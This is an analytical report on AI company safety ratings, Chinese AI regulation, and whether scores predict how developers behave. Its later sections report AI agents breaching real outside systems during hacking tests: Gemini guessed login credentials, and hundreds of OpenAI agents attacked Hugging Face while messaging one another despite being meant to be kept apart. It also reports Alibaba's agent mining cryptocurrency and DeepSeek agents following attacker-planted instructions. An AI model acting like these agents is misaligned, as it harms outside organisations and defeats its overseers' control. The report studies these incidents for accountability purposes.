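| Company | FLI overall, July 2026 | FLI Risk Assessment | FLI Current Harms | Transparency Index, December 2025 | Index points on risks and model mitigations (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | Not scored | – |
| Alibaba | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | 26 | 0 |
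| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | 32 | 2 |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | 31 | 1 |

MiniMax, 01.AI and Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, have no score from any of the three raters.

The Transparency Index gives little evidence that Chinese developers are especially secretive. Wan and colleagues group DeepSeek and Alibaba with Meta as influential open-model developers that disclose relatively little. They found that American companies score only slightly higher than others, mostly because they publish more about what happens after release, such as their usage policies. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba wrote its own report for the index, an omission that usually lowers a company's score. Among the six companies that did not write one, DeepSeek ranked second and Alibaba third, behind Anthropic and ahead of Mistral, Midjourney and xAI.

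### Ahead of Meta on harms, failing on risk

Z.ai and Alibaba both scored well above Meta in FLI's Current Harms domain, which accounts for about a third of Z.ai's total score. But both failed Risk Assessment, where Meta got a D+.

The benchmarks explain part of their lead in Current Harms, and Meta's record on children's safety explains another part. The Chinese companies' incident entries are shorter. Besides Alibaba's cryptocurrency-mining agent, they include two lapses over users' data:

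- A Chinese state cybersecurity centre publicly named Z.ai's Qingyan chatbot for collecting more user data than people had agreed to.
- Researchers at the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with over a million records that included users' chats. Someone secured it within about half an hour of Wiz's warning, but DeepSeek never replied.

FLI's incident evidence relies heavily on English-language reporting and American court cases. A chatbot used mostly in Chinese could cause similar harm but appear much less often in these sources. The C- is therefore better evidence of how the models perform on benchmarks than of how much harm they have caused.

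The F grades in Risk Assessment reflect how little information the reviewers had. For Alibaba and DeepSeek, the Future of Life Institute found nothing on any of the six indicators, which range from tests for dangerous capabilities to bug bounties. Z.ai told the institute in its survey response that the model it released was the same version that had gone through its final round of safety tests, but it didn't describe the tests. In its technical report, Z.ai said GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a test of whether an AI can find security holes in real software, but it presented the score as a measure of ability and drew no conclusion about risk.

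One benchmark in the Current Harms domain does relate to severe risks. The Center for AI Safety asks each model expert virology questions that it should refuse, because the answers could help someone misuse a virus. FLI calls the result a refusal rate but treats lower numbers as better, so it is presumably the percentage of questions the model did *not* refuse.

| Model | Hazardous virology questions not refused | Score for being hijacked or misused as an agent (lower is better) |
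|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.3% | 44.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 43.9% | 90.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.0% | 41.5 |
| GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | 98.4% | 75.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.5% | 68.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max (Alibaba) | 99.5% | Not available |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100.0% | 90.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100.0% | 90.9 |

The Chinese models did badly on virology, but so did Google's and Mistral's. GLM did badly even though it came first on AIR-Bench's much broader test of refusals, so a model can evidently refuse requests on most forbidden subjects and still help with dangerous biology. The consequences also differ between companies, because Anthropic and OpenAI run separate filters around their models to catch biological requests, while anyone who downloads GLM's weights can run the model without a filter.

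### What Chinese law makes a company do

Chinese developers work under much more AI-specific regulation than these grades might suggest. FLI gave its panel a guide that sorts the regulations into five layers.

| Layer | Example | What a company has to do | What happens if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| National laws and rules | Interim Measures on generative AI services (2023) | File its algorithms with the regulator, assess security before launch, label AI output and keep records of where training data came from | Fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, suspension, removal from app stores, and prison in criminal cases |
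| Local rules | Shenzhen's AI regulations (2022) | Meet limited local duties, such as ethics reviews of high-risk uses | Mostly lost subsidies, tax benefits or access to computing power |
| Recommended standards | GB/T 45654-2025 on the security of generative AI services | Nothing directly, but regulators use the standard to judge compliance with national rules | The company may fail under the national rule |
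| Drafts | Shanghai's draft standard for testing multimodal models | Nothing yet, though many companies prepare early | No penalty |
| Policy guidance | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Nothing legally | Lost official support and political friction |

GB/T 45654-2025 is only a "recommended" standard, but it sets out how to do the security assessment that national rules require. The previous version, from 2024, required a company to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90% of a sample of the answers were acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. Most of the risks listed in that version concerned content, including politically forbidden material, discrimination and violations of personal rights.

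A company that has to pass such a test will train its model to refuse forbidden requests, which may help explain GLM's result on AIR-Bench. The test results go to the regulator, so foreign buyers usually can't read them.

Since 2025 a Chinese national standard has also required visible labels on AI output that could mislead people, and hidden data in each file that identifies the company and the piece of content. FLI credits all three Chinese companies with marking both text and images because of this standard. Among the six Western companies, it found working text watermarks only at Google. Google's entry describes a system the company has built, whereas the entry for the Chinese companies describes what the law requires and assumes that they comply. That assumption is reasonable for services inside China, where FLI reports that the government actively enforces the standard.

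The rules have also changed since FLI's evidence window closed on 3 June 2026. National measures on AI services that imitate human companions took effect on 15 July. The *South China Morning Post* reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable users' custom humanlike agents as the measures were about to take effect, a change that didn't require either company to publish a voluntary policy.

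None of the binding national rules requires a company to test whether its model could help build a biological weapon or escape human control. Shenzhen's regulations require advance assessment of high-risk applications but don't specify which risks to assess. They also don't apply to Z.ai in Beijing or to DeepSeek and Alibaba in Zhejiang province.

Chinese documents without legal force do cover severe risks. Shanghai's draft lists biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication as dangerous capabilities, but a later article of the draft requires testing only for cyberattacks, including malicious code, phishing and password cracking. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which is only guidance, goes further and recommends that developers test regularly for a possible loss of control.

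FLI's guide is inconsistent about China's recommended standards. Its section on risk assessment says that no national standard, mandatory or recommended, explicitly addresses frontier AI risks. But its section on safety frameworks describes a voluntary risk management standard whose appendix lists weapons development and loss of control among the sources of risk. Both sections say that no binding standard covers these risks, but a reviewer who read only the first would underestimate how far official Chinese documents already recognise them.

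### A different habit of disclosure, or missing tests?

Chinese companies can reasonably object to ratings like these. A developer in the United States shows that it takes risk seriously by publishing its own policy, while one in China deals mainly with regulators, follows official standards and often adapts to drafts before they become law. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that this difference may partly explain why voluntary commitments are scarce in China. It also says it isn't obvious whether companies are more likely to keep their own promises or to follow rules that aren't yet in force.

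Three of the ten Information Sharing indicators also fit Western companies better. They cover participation in the G7's reporting scheme, the EU's code of practice and the Seoul commitments, and China isn't a member of the G7 or the EU. If the panel had weighted all ten indicators equally, these three could have added at most about 0.2 points to a company's total. That would raise Z.ai from a D- to a D but be far too little to close the gap with Google DeepMind.

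Different disclosure habits can't explain everything. When FLI asked Z.ai about independent testing before release, Z.ai replied that it had commissioned none. Chinese developers also publish a good deal when they choose to. Alibaba described its agent's cryptocurrency mining in a research paper, and Z.ai and DeepSeek release technical reports with their models. If a company publishes pages about how it trained a model and how well the model writes code, its silence about biological weapons is harder to attribute to a general reluctance to disclose.

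In 2024 Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba signed a set of domestic industry promises, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, published by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. Signatories promise to test their models, particularly in fields such as healthcare, finance and law, to run regular security tests on their infrastructure, and to tell the public about their models' limitations. They also promise to strengthen the assessment of misuse "in frontier fields", but that commitment includes no threshold or conditions for holding back a model, so a scorer using SaferAI's checklist would find very little to credit.

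More detailed Chinese work exists outside these companies. In 2025 Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing frontier risks. It sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning, much like the thresholds in American frameworks. The laboratory then tested a range of Chinese and foreign models and reported that none had crossed a red line. Chinese developers therefore have a local template for a safety framework and an example of how to test against it, so they can't easily argue that such documents belong only to Western regulation.

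The evidence suggests that Z.ai's models have not undergone such tests, at least by outsiders. Outsiders cannot tell whether Alibaba and DeepSeek run no such tests or keep the results private. The panel gave all three companies an F, and FLI recommended, in almost the same words, that each publish a safety framework, move beyond "passive deference to regulation", and set up a whistleblowing policy. A Chinese company that had done serious testing without disclosing it would have received the same grade and advice.

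### What changes when the company sells abroad

The 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company that offers a model only to foreigners doesn't have to meet them. The security assessment and labels that support Z.ai's reputation at home may therefore not cover the service a foreign customer uses, and they don't cover downloaded weights running on the customer's own computers. FLI's reviewers concluded that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect China's regulatory environment, which is a reason for foreign buyers to be cautious about relying on those ratings.

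Foreign law fills some of this gap. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based. Every such company needs a copyright policy and must publish a summary of its training data, even if the model is open. The most demanding duties apply only to models with "systemic risk". A company can demonstrate compliance with these by following the EU's code of practice. FLI summarises what that involves:

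- The company always has to consider four risks, namely chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
- It has to test the model with state-of-the-art methods and report the results to the EU's AI Office.
- It has to bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed or it can't find any evaluators after reasonable efforts.

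Z.ai currently does little of this in public, so a great deal depends on whether its models fall into this category. The law presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Z.ai has said that GLM-5 uses 40 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb multiplies these two numbers together and then by six:

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (28.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴

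That is about two-thirds of the European threshold. The estimate is rough and leaves out later stages of training, which could bring the total closer to the threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below it. Still, the duty to test for severe risks may well not have applied to the developer of one of China's leading models.

American state laws are even less likely to apply. California's SB 53 covers only developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, about fifteen times the estimate for training GLM-5. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have very similar provisions on transparency reports. A buyer should check how much computing power was used to train a Chinese model before assuming that any of these laws covers it.

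Governments have also restricted particular products. Italy's data protection authority moved to block DeepSeek's app in January 2025, and Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government devices soon afterwards. These decisions were mostly about personal data and national security, so they are little help in judging the risk to a hospital that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own computers. Such a hospital doesn't send patients' data to China, but its model is still easy to hijack.

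Stock exchange filings are a less obvious source of information. Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and companies that list there must describe the material risks to their business. Their prospectuses and annual reports are good places to look for overseas sales, legal disputes and the effects of American sanctions. Companies write these documents for investors, so they are unlikely to include whether a model helps people grow viruses.

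### When a government tests a rival's models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests American models before release by agreement with their developers. It can also test Chinese models without permission by downloading their weights. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, the most secure of the three complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were twelve times as likely as the American models to follow instructions planted by an attacker.

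This is the kind of evidence that company ratings lack, but the evaluator had an interest in the result. The Commerce Department promotes American AI and runs the export controls against Chinese developers. Its announcement presented the evaluation as a contest between American AI and an adversary's. Part of the evaluation measured how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives, which may matter to a buyer but is separate from security.

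The best way to check CAISI's finding is to look for the same result from another source. DeepSeek also did worse in the Center for AI Safety's tests of AI agents, where DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90.9 and GPT-5.5 scored 41.5 (lower is better). This gap is much smaller than CAISI's twelvefold one, though the two sets of tests use different models and attacks. CAISI's warning about DeepSeek therefore looks sound. But Grok and Mistral did about as badly as DeepSeek, so a buyer who avoided only Chinese models could still choose one with the same weakness.

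The US government's claims about military links need the same caution. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Z.ai and ten affiliates on its Entity List, saying they advanced China's military modernisation. Z.ai replied that the decision had no factual basis. The listing restricts exports to Z.ai. It doesn't by itself forbid anyone to buy from the company, but it could affect Z.ai's access to American chips and worry customers with US government contracts. American officials have made similar allegations about Alibaba, which denies them, and about DeepSeek, which hasn't responded. DeepSeek wasn't on any American trade blacklist as of June 2026.

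### A record for Z.ai

A buyer or regulator can learn more from a list of what is known about a company, and why it did each thing, than from a single D-. The reasons matter because a company can drop a voluntary practice at any time, and may not follow a practice abroad if only China requires it. The record below counts Hong Kong as abroad because its securities law is separate from the mainland's.

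| Item | What is known | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Needed before a public launch in mainland China | Required by Chinese law |
| Labels on AI output | Needed for services in mainland China | Required by Chinese law; practice abroad unknown |
| Handling of personal data | Z.ai trains on users' inputs by default, and a state centre has criticised its Qingyan app | Lawful handling required by Chinese law, and abroad by local privacy laws |
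| Copyright policy and summary of training data | Needed for any general-purpose model on the EU market | Required abroad; compliance unknown |
| Disclosure of business risks to investors | Listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 | Required abroad |
| Safety framework | Promised in the Seoul commitments; FLI found none by June 2026 | Voluntary |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Z.ai says it tested the version of GLM-5 that it released | Voluntary; methods and results unknown |
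| Outside testing before release | Z.ai says it commissioned none | Voluntary, unless the EU's systemic-risk rules apply |
| Safety team | At least ten technical staff, who work on preventing jailbreaks and filtering harmful requests | Voluntary |
| Emergency response | Some evidence, but FLI's report leaves its source unclear | Unknown |
| Whistleblowing | FLI found no clear channel and no reports of retaliation | Unknown |

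The entry on emergency response shows why a buyer should check the evidence with the company. FLI's evidence on Alibaba includes survey answers about a 24-hour duty roster, a practice drill and the ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours, but Alibaba didn't answer the survey. The answers probably came from Z.ai, which did answer it and which FLI praises elsewhere for its "meaningful incident-response infrastructure". Z.ai could easily confirm whether the answers are its own.

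Most of these entries describe GLM-5, and the benchmark results come from GLM 5.1, but Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 by September 2026. A buyer should therefore ask which statements still hold for the model on offer. The most useful items to request are the security assessment filed with the Chinese regulator, any results on biological and cyber risks, and an estimate of the total computing power used in training, which would show how close the model is to the European threshold.

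Because Z.ai's weights are open, a buyer who doesn't trust the company's answers, or CAISI's motives, can download the model and pay an independent laboratory to repeat the virology and hijacking tests. No American company in FLI's index releases the weights of its best model.

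## Comparing scores with what companies did

Nobody has yet shown that AI companies with higher safety ratings behave more safely, though a hospital that chooses a developer by its rating is assuming that they do. Some evidence, from promises that companies made in 2023 and accidents in the summer of 2026, suggests three ways in which a company's conduct can fail to match its score. The company can fail to do what it promised, withdraw the promise after earning credit for it, or have a problem that outsiders don't learn about in time.

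### Did companies keep their promises?

xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a system card, although it had published a draft safety framework five months earlier. SaferAI's 16% for xAI takes no account of this, because SaferAI reads only frameworks.

xAI's wording also makes it hard to say what would count as a broken promise. In the August 2025 version, as the Future of Life Institute (FLI) summarises it, xAI only "intends" to publish its benchmark results. It also argues that the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks a benchmark identifies. A company that commits itself to so little will seldom break its word. Simply counting broken promises would therefore favour the companies that hedge most, so a fair comparison needs companies that all promised the same thing.

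In 2023 the White House persuaded fifteen companies to sign eight voluntary commitments on AI, and Apple signed in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws and publish what their models can and can't do. Nobody set up a way to monitor whether they kept these promises.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. They turned the text of the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. One indicator was whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams. To earn that point, a company had to identify such a team publicly and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection earned it.

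Two people separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363 (75.6%). Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people would agree on yes-or-no questions about half the time by chance, so 75.6% is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement arose because the companies' commitments are vague about what "protecting children" or "advancing privacy" would involve.

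OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Amazon and Meta each got 66.7%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The average was 53.3%. Companies did best on promises that also helped sales when kept. All sixteen reported their models' capabilities, while only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government.

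Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the company scores support the lower figure. Eleven companies scored zero, three scored two of the three possible points, and the other two must have scored one each, for a total of 8 out of 48 points, or about 17%.

These scores could understate or overstate what companies did. A company may guard its model weights well without saying so, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. On the other hand, fourteen companies got full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they don't make models that produce either.

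Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other behaviour contradicted them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. In July 2026 FLI's panel judged Meta's overall performance on Current Harms and gave it a D-, largely because of its record on children's safety.

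OpenAI, Anthropic and Google score highest in both this study and FLI's index. This agreement doesn't necessarily confirm either ranking, because both reward companies for publishing, and companies with more staff tend to publish more. The study also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, since some would have tested their models and written reports anyway.

### Good whistleblowing policies, mixed records

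FLI's staff scored each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points, most of them based on international standards, and separately collected reports of how the company had treated people who spoke up. The table includes one of the 29 points, whether the policy clearly states that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements can't stop anyone from reporting a safety problem.

| Company | Policy overall (of 10) | Exception to non-disparagement agreements (of 10) | What FLI recorded about its conduct |
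|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | 9 | Gave up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in 2024; no reported retaliation since mid-2025 |
| Google | 5.6 | 9 | Several retaliation claims, some disputed and one dismissed |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | 7 | Fired an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature, citing sexual discrimination |
| Meta | 4.7 | 0 | Enforces a non-disparagement agreement against a former director |
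| xAI | 1.0 | 0 | Staff leaked documents about the use of their faces in training |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | 0 | In 2021 dismissed an employee who had accused her manager of sexual assault |
| Mistral | 0.5 | 0 | Nothing reported |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0 | Nothing reported |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | 0 | Nothing reported |

FLI's reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba didn't match their policies. The evidence is strongest for Meta. It obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars a former director from promoting her memoir, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach.

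The evidence is weaker for Google. An AI engineer says the company unfairly fired him after he protested against its military work, which Google disputes. A sales employee who had reported a manager's misconduct also brought three claims, but a judge dismissed them all. Alibaba had hardly any policy to compare with its record.

Meta's policy contained a warning, but the average hid it. Meta scored 10 for listing forbidden kinds of retaliation and 10 for protecting staff who report breaches of its safety framework. It scored 0 for the exception to non-disparagement agreements, and this is the kind of agreement it went on enforcing. Somebody who wanted to predict Meta's behaviour would have done better with that one line than with the overall 4.7. (This is a single case, and the memoir isn't about the safety of AI models.)

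The blank records at the bottom of the table offer little reassurance, because Google employs far more people than Mistral or Z.ai and English-speaking journalists watch it much more closely, so more of its disputes become public. None of the nine companies scored anything for tracking how well its whistleblowing system works, for example by counting cases of retaliation. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether a company's record is blank because nobody has suffered for speaking up or because employees are afraid to do so.

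### Promises withdrawn after earning credit

A company can also avoid breaking its written policy by changing it. In July 2026 FLI's panel concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. The four cases differ a good deal.

Anthropic made the clearest change in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral pause commitment. Version 3.2 of its policy, which the panel read, allows Anthropic to justify going ahead partly by comparing its risks and safeguards with its competitors'. If that comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it. One reviewer described the new position as a "consideration" of a pause that depends on competitors.

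OpenAI's framework still requires it to halt development at the highest capability threshold. The clause the reviewers criticised lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards in response to the risks that other developers' models already pose. According to FLI, OpenAI can do this only if it acknowledges the change publicly, the overall risk of severe harm does not increase, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's. The clause dates from April 2025, so it was already in force when the panel graded OpenAI for both 2025 editions.

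The panel's case against Google DeepMind and Meta is harder to follow because FLI gives the verdict without quoting the old wording beside the new. One reviewer wrote that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions. The April 2026 version allows a release only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable, and FLI couldn't tell who inside the company can stop a release over its executives' objections.

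According to FLI's summary, Meta's Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. The summary doesn't mention an option to stop.

Anthropic had justified its change as a response to a collective action problem. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they supported having the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms that others could verify. FLI notes that the proposals didn't define what would start or end the pause. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown in September after the run of accidents described below, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the call.

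The argument has some force, because if the most careful company stops alone, less careful ones may overtake it. FLI's panel replied that a promise to pause that depends on what competitors do encourages a race to the bottom, since every company can point to another that hasn't stopped. It wants each company to treat the pause as a firm commitment, whatever its competitors do.

Whichever side is right, the new promises are much harder to check. An outsider could have seen whether Anthropic kept training without the safeguards it had promised, but would have far more trouble showing that Anthropic misjudged its own risks relative to OpenAI's, particularly since Anthropic makes the comparison itself.

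The change had little effect on the ratings. Anthropic kept its C+ and the best grade for Safety Frameworks, although one reviewer wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". SaferAI's score of 34% still includes credit for the old pledge. Neither scheme has an indicator for whether a company keeps its promises in force, so a company that withdraws a pledge scores, at worst, the same as if it had never made it.

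It isn't clear that withdrawing a promise should lower a company's score by more than that. If Anthropic never expected to pause alone, its new policy describes its likely conduct more accurately than the old one did, and a lower score would punish it for being candid. But in that case the earlier score overstated how safely the company would behave. A rater could address this by keeping every old version of the policy and reporting, next to the score, how long each important promise has lasted.

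FLI found that between 2024 and 2026 all four companies also reversed their earlier bans on military uses of their models. Any rating that gave them credit for those bans recorded policies that they had dropped by 2026.

### What nobody outside knew in June 2026

FLI's panel received its evidence on 3 June 2026. Some of the year's most important events had already happened, and others followed within days of publication.

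| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April onwards | Anthropic's models breach three outside organisations during security tests |
| May | Google's Gemini breaks into three companies' systems during a security test |
| 3 June | FLI's evidence window closes |
| 7 July | FLI publishes its grades |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face during a security test |
| Late July | Irregular, the firm that ran Google's test, notifies the developers concerned |
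| 30 July | Anthropic discloses its cases |
| 18 September | Google confirms its case |

In each case, the developer wanted to measure how well a model could hack, and the model attacked real systems. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's test used a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one. Irregular said Gemini shouldn't have been able to get online. Gemini stopped once it had reached real companies, and Google says it doesn't consider the case misalignment.

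The attack on Hugging Face was much larger. METR investigated it and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, and that agents had been exchanging messages even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

A better questionnaire probably wouldn't have revealed the Gemini incidents to FLI. The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* reports that Google detected the incidents in July, and Irregular says it told the developers late that month. If so, Google could have answered all of FLI's questions honestly in May without mentioning them. An auditor with access to the test logs might have noticed the incidents, but only if the auditor had checked whether the targets were real.

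The companies' responses once they knew are easier to compare. Anthropic published its cases on 30 July. Google told the affected companies and the authorities, but it confirmed the incidents publicly only after the *Wall Street Journal* reported them, about seven weeks after Irregular's notice. Google felt the incidents didn't require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). This fits FLI's grades for Information Sharing, which were B+ for Anthropic and B- for Google DeepMind.

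### The best testers had the accidents

OpenAI's case looks worse for the index. FLI's report said OpenAI led in Risk Assessment because it tested for more risks and worked with a wider range of outside testers. Four days later, OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face during the kind of test that had earned the company credit.

The lead was small, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all received a C+. More importantly, none of the six indicators in that domain measures whether a company can run a dangerous test safely, so a laboratory can score well on all six and still let something escape.

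Other parts of FLI's report came closer. FLI gave OpenAI only a D+ for Existential Safety, the domain that includes monitoring and control of models used internally. It also advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before using a model widely inside the company, because some outside testing had finished only after that use had begun. The advice concerned everyday internal use, not security tests, but it addressed dangers that arise before release.

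The four developers that have acknowledged accidents of this kind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are also the top four in FLI's ranking. If accidents happened to four of the nine companies at random, the chance that those four would be exactly the top four is 1 in 126. Taken at face value, the ranking is the reverse of what the accident record would suggest.

A more likely explanation is that these four have highly capable models, test them for hacking and hire outsiders to help. A company that never ran such a test couldn't have had this kind of accident, and one that ran it badly and kept quiet wouldn't appear on the list. The cases also aren't independent, as Irregular confirmed to Sabin that the same problems with its testing led to the incidents at several developers. A source told her that Irregular and the developers hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so they probably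 share the blame.

xAI allows a slightly better test, because the rating came before the event. In December 2025 FLI's panel gave it a D and ranked it fourth of eight. Around the turn of the year its Grok model produced sexualised images on an enormous scale. The overall ranking had given no particular warning. SaferAI had given xAI 5% for risk treatment, the dimension that covers safeguards, which was the lowest score of the twelve companies. That looks like a successful prediction, although SaferAI was scoring plans for catastrophic risks and the images were a different kind of harm.

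### What the raters can say in reply

FLI says that it can't verify companies' claims, and warns that the gap between what leaders say and what their companies do makes stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". It therefore can't fairly be accused of hiding the problem. But FLI also presents the index as an assessment of how responsibly companies develop and deploy AI, and someone who sees only the letter grades will take it as one.

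Raters can also reply that disclosing an accident is good practice. If every admission lowered a company's score, companies would have a reason to keep quiet, and raters would know even less than they do now. FLI's incident indicator sensibly includes how a company responded. Raters could also separate accidents that a company reported itself from those that journalists uncovered. Google would then be marked down more for its case than Anthropic would for its own.

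A handful of incidents can't settle whether a ranking is right. Even the safest airline can have a crash in a year when a careless one has none. The accidents of 2026 don't show that OpenAI is less careful than Mistral, and outsiders know almost nothing about Mistral's testing. For the same reason, FLI's supporters can't cite xAI's failures as proof that the index works.

### What a proper test would need

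A validity study would need a measure of conduct that doesn't come from the documents the raters scored. Direct tests of models are one source. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research non-profit FAR.AI reported large differences between the safeguards of four leading models. Such tests cover only part of what the ratings are meant to measure. For governance, researchers would need to know whether companies ran the tests they promised, whether anybody overruled the safety staff and what happened to employees who complained.

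They would need this information for every company, including those that disclose least. OpenAI's agreements with METR and three other evaluators could provide some of it, but only for OpenAI. Without similar access to developers near the bottom of the ranking, researchers would repeat the mistake of counting accidents only where somebody looks for them.

Comparisons of accident counts also have to account for how many opportunities each developer had for accidents. A developer that runs a thousand hacking tests and has one escape may be more careful than one that runs ten and has none. Counts of harm to users need the same adjustment. Capability matters too, because a weak model that escapes a test can do less damage.

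To test whether the scores predict what companies do, researchers should fix the ratings on a certain date, decide in advance which events will count, and then record what happens over the next year or two. The people who judge the events shouldn't know the ratings. xAI's F in Current Harms can't count as a successful prediction of the Grok images, because the panel gave the F partly in response to them.

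The hardest problem is the small sample. With nine companies, a rank correlation between scores and conduct has to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. FLI's four editions contain 30 overall grades, but most are repeated grades for the same few companies, so they provide much less evidence than 30 independent cases would.

Testing single indicators against the behaviour they relate to would be more practical. For instance, researchers could test whether companies whose policies contain an exception to non-disparagement agreements pursue fewer of their critics. They could include many companies outside AI to get a larger sample.

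A rating should also predict a company's conduct better than a simple measure does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the best scores, but they are also among the developers that publish the most about their models. If the page count of a company's system cards predicted its conduct as well as a panel of seven experts does, the experts' judgement would add very little.

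## Using ratings to hold companies to account

A low score hurts a company only if a regulator, customer, investor, insurer, employee or journalist acts on it. The best-documented attempts to use scores this way are by investors.

### What investors have done with scores

*Plugging the AI transparency gap* (World Benchmarking Alliance, 2025) gives the best case history of investors using ratings to press companies. The alliance is a non-profit that scores 200 technology companies on subjects including their openness about AI. In September 2022 it launched a coalition of investors, who used its scores to press 44 companies to publish ethical AI principles. Within a year and a half, 19 had done so. By November 2025 the coalition had 64 investors, who together manage $11.3 trillion, and was asking how companies apply their principles and who oversees AI.

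WBA's benchmark covers phone companies and chipmakers as well as AI developers, and focuses more on human rights than on catastrophic risk, but investors would have the same problem with a safety rating. The coalition had contacted 76 companies by then. Of these, 52 replied and 31 agreed to meet. Microsoft was the only one of the five largest technology companies actively talking to the coalition. Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Meta had a poor record of responding.

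Shareholders can put a proposal to a vote when a company won't talk to them. In 2026 three investors, SHARE, Parnassus Investments and PFA Pension, asked Alphabet's board to write oversight of AI into the charter of its audit committee. PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* reproduces the proposal, which cites no safety rating. The investors argue in it that competitors such as Microsoft and Cisco have already given a board committee this job, and a press release by SHARE (2026) adds Meta. The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) panel graded Meta's governance slightly below Google DeepMind's, but the investors counted Meta ahead on whether a board committee is assigned to oversee AI, which anyone can check in a published charter.

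Other AI proposals overlap only partly with what the safety ratings measure. *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) found that most AI-related proposals concerned social matters such as child safety, misinformation and jobs. Social proposals of all kinds became less common at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta between 2024 and 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (Glass Lewis, 2026).

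Investors can also vote against directors. In April 2026 CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, announced that it may withhold votes where there is evidence of "failed and/or insufficient oversight of AI-related risks". *NY Common joins allocator push on company AI transparency* (2026) reports this and a similar rule at San Francisco's pension fund. The quoted wording does not specify what counts as evidence. A single indicator with a source and a date could serve as evidence much better than a grade such as D+.

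The biggest American asset managers have done less. Majority Action's *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026) found that they had no public framework for limiting AI risks in their portfolios, although some had handed proxy voting to internal AI systems. Railpen, which manages British railway workers' pensions, built its own benchmarking tool, described in its *Navigating AI* (2026). An outside safety rating would probably have been little use in its place, because a pension fund owns shares in many companies that use AI and very few that develop frontier models.

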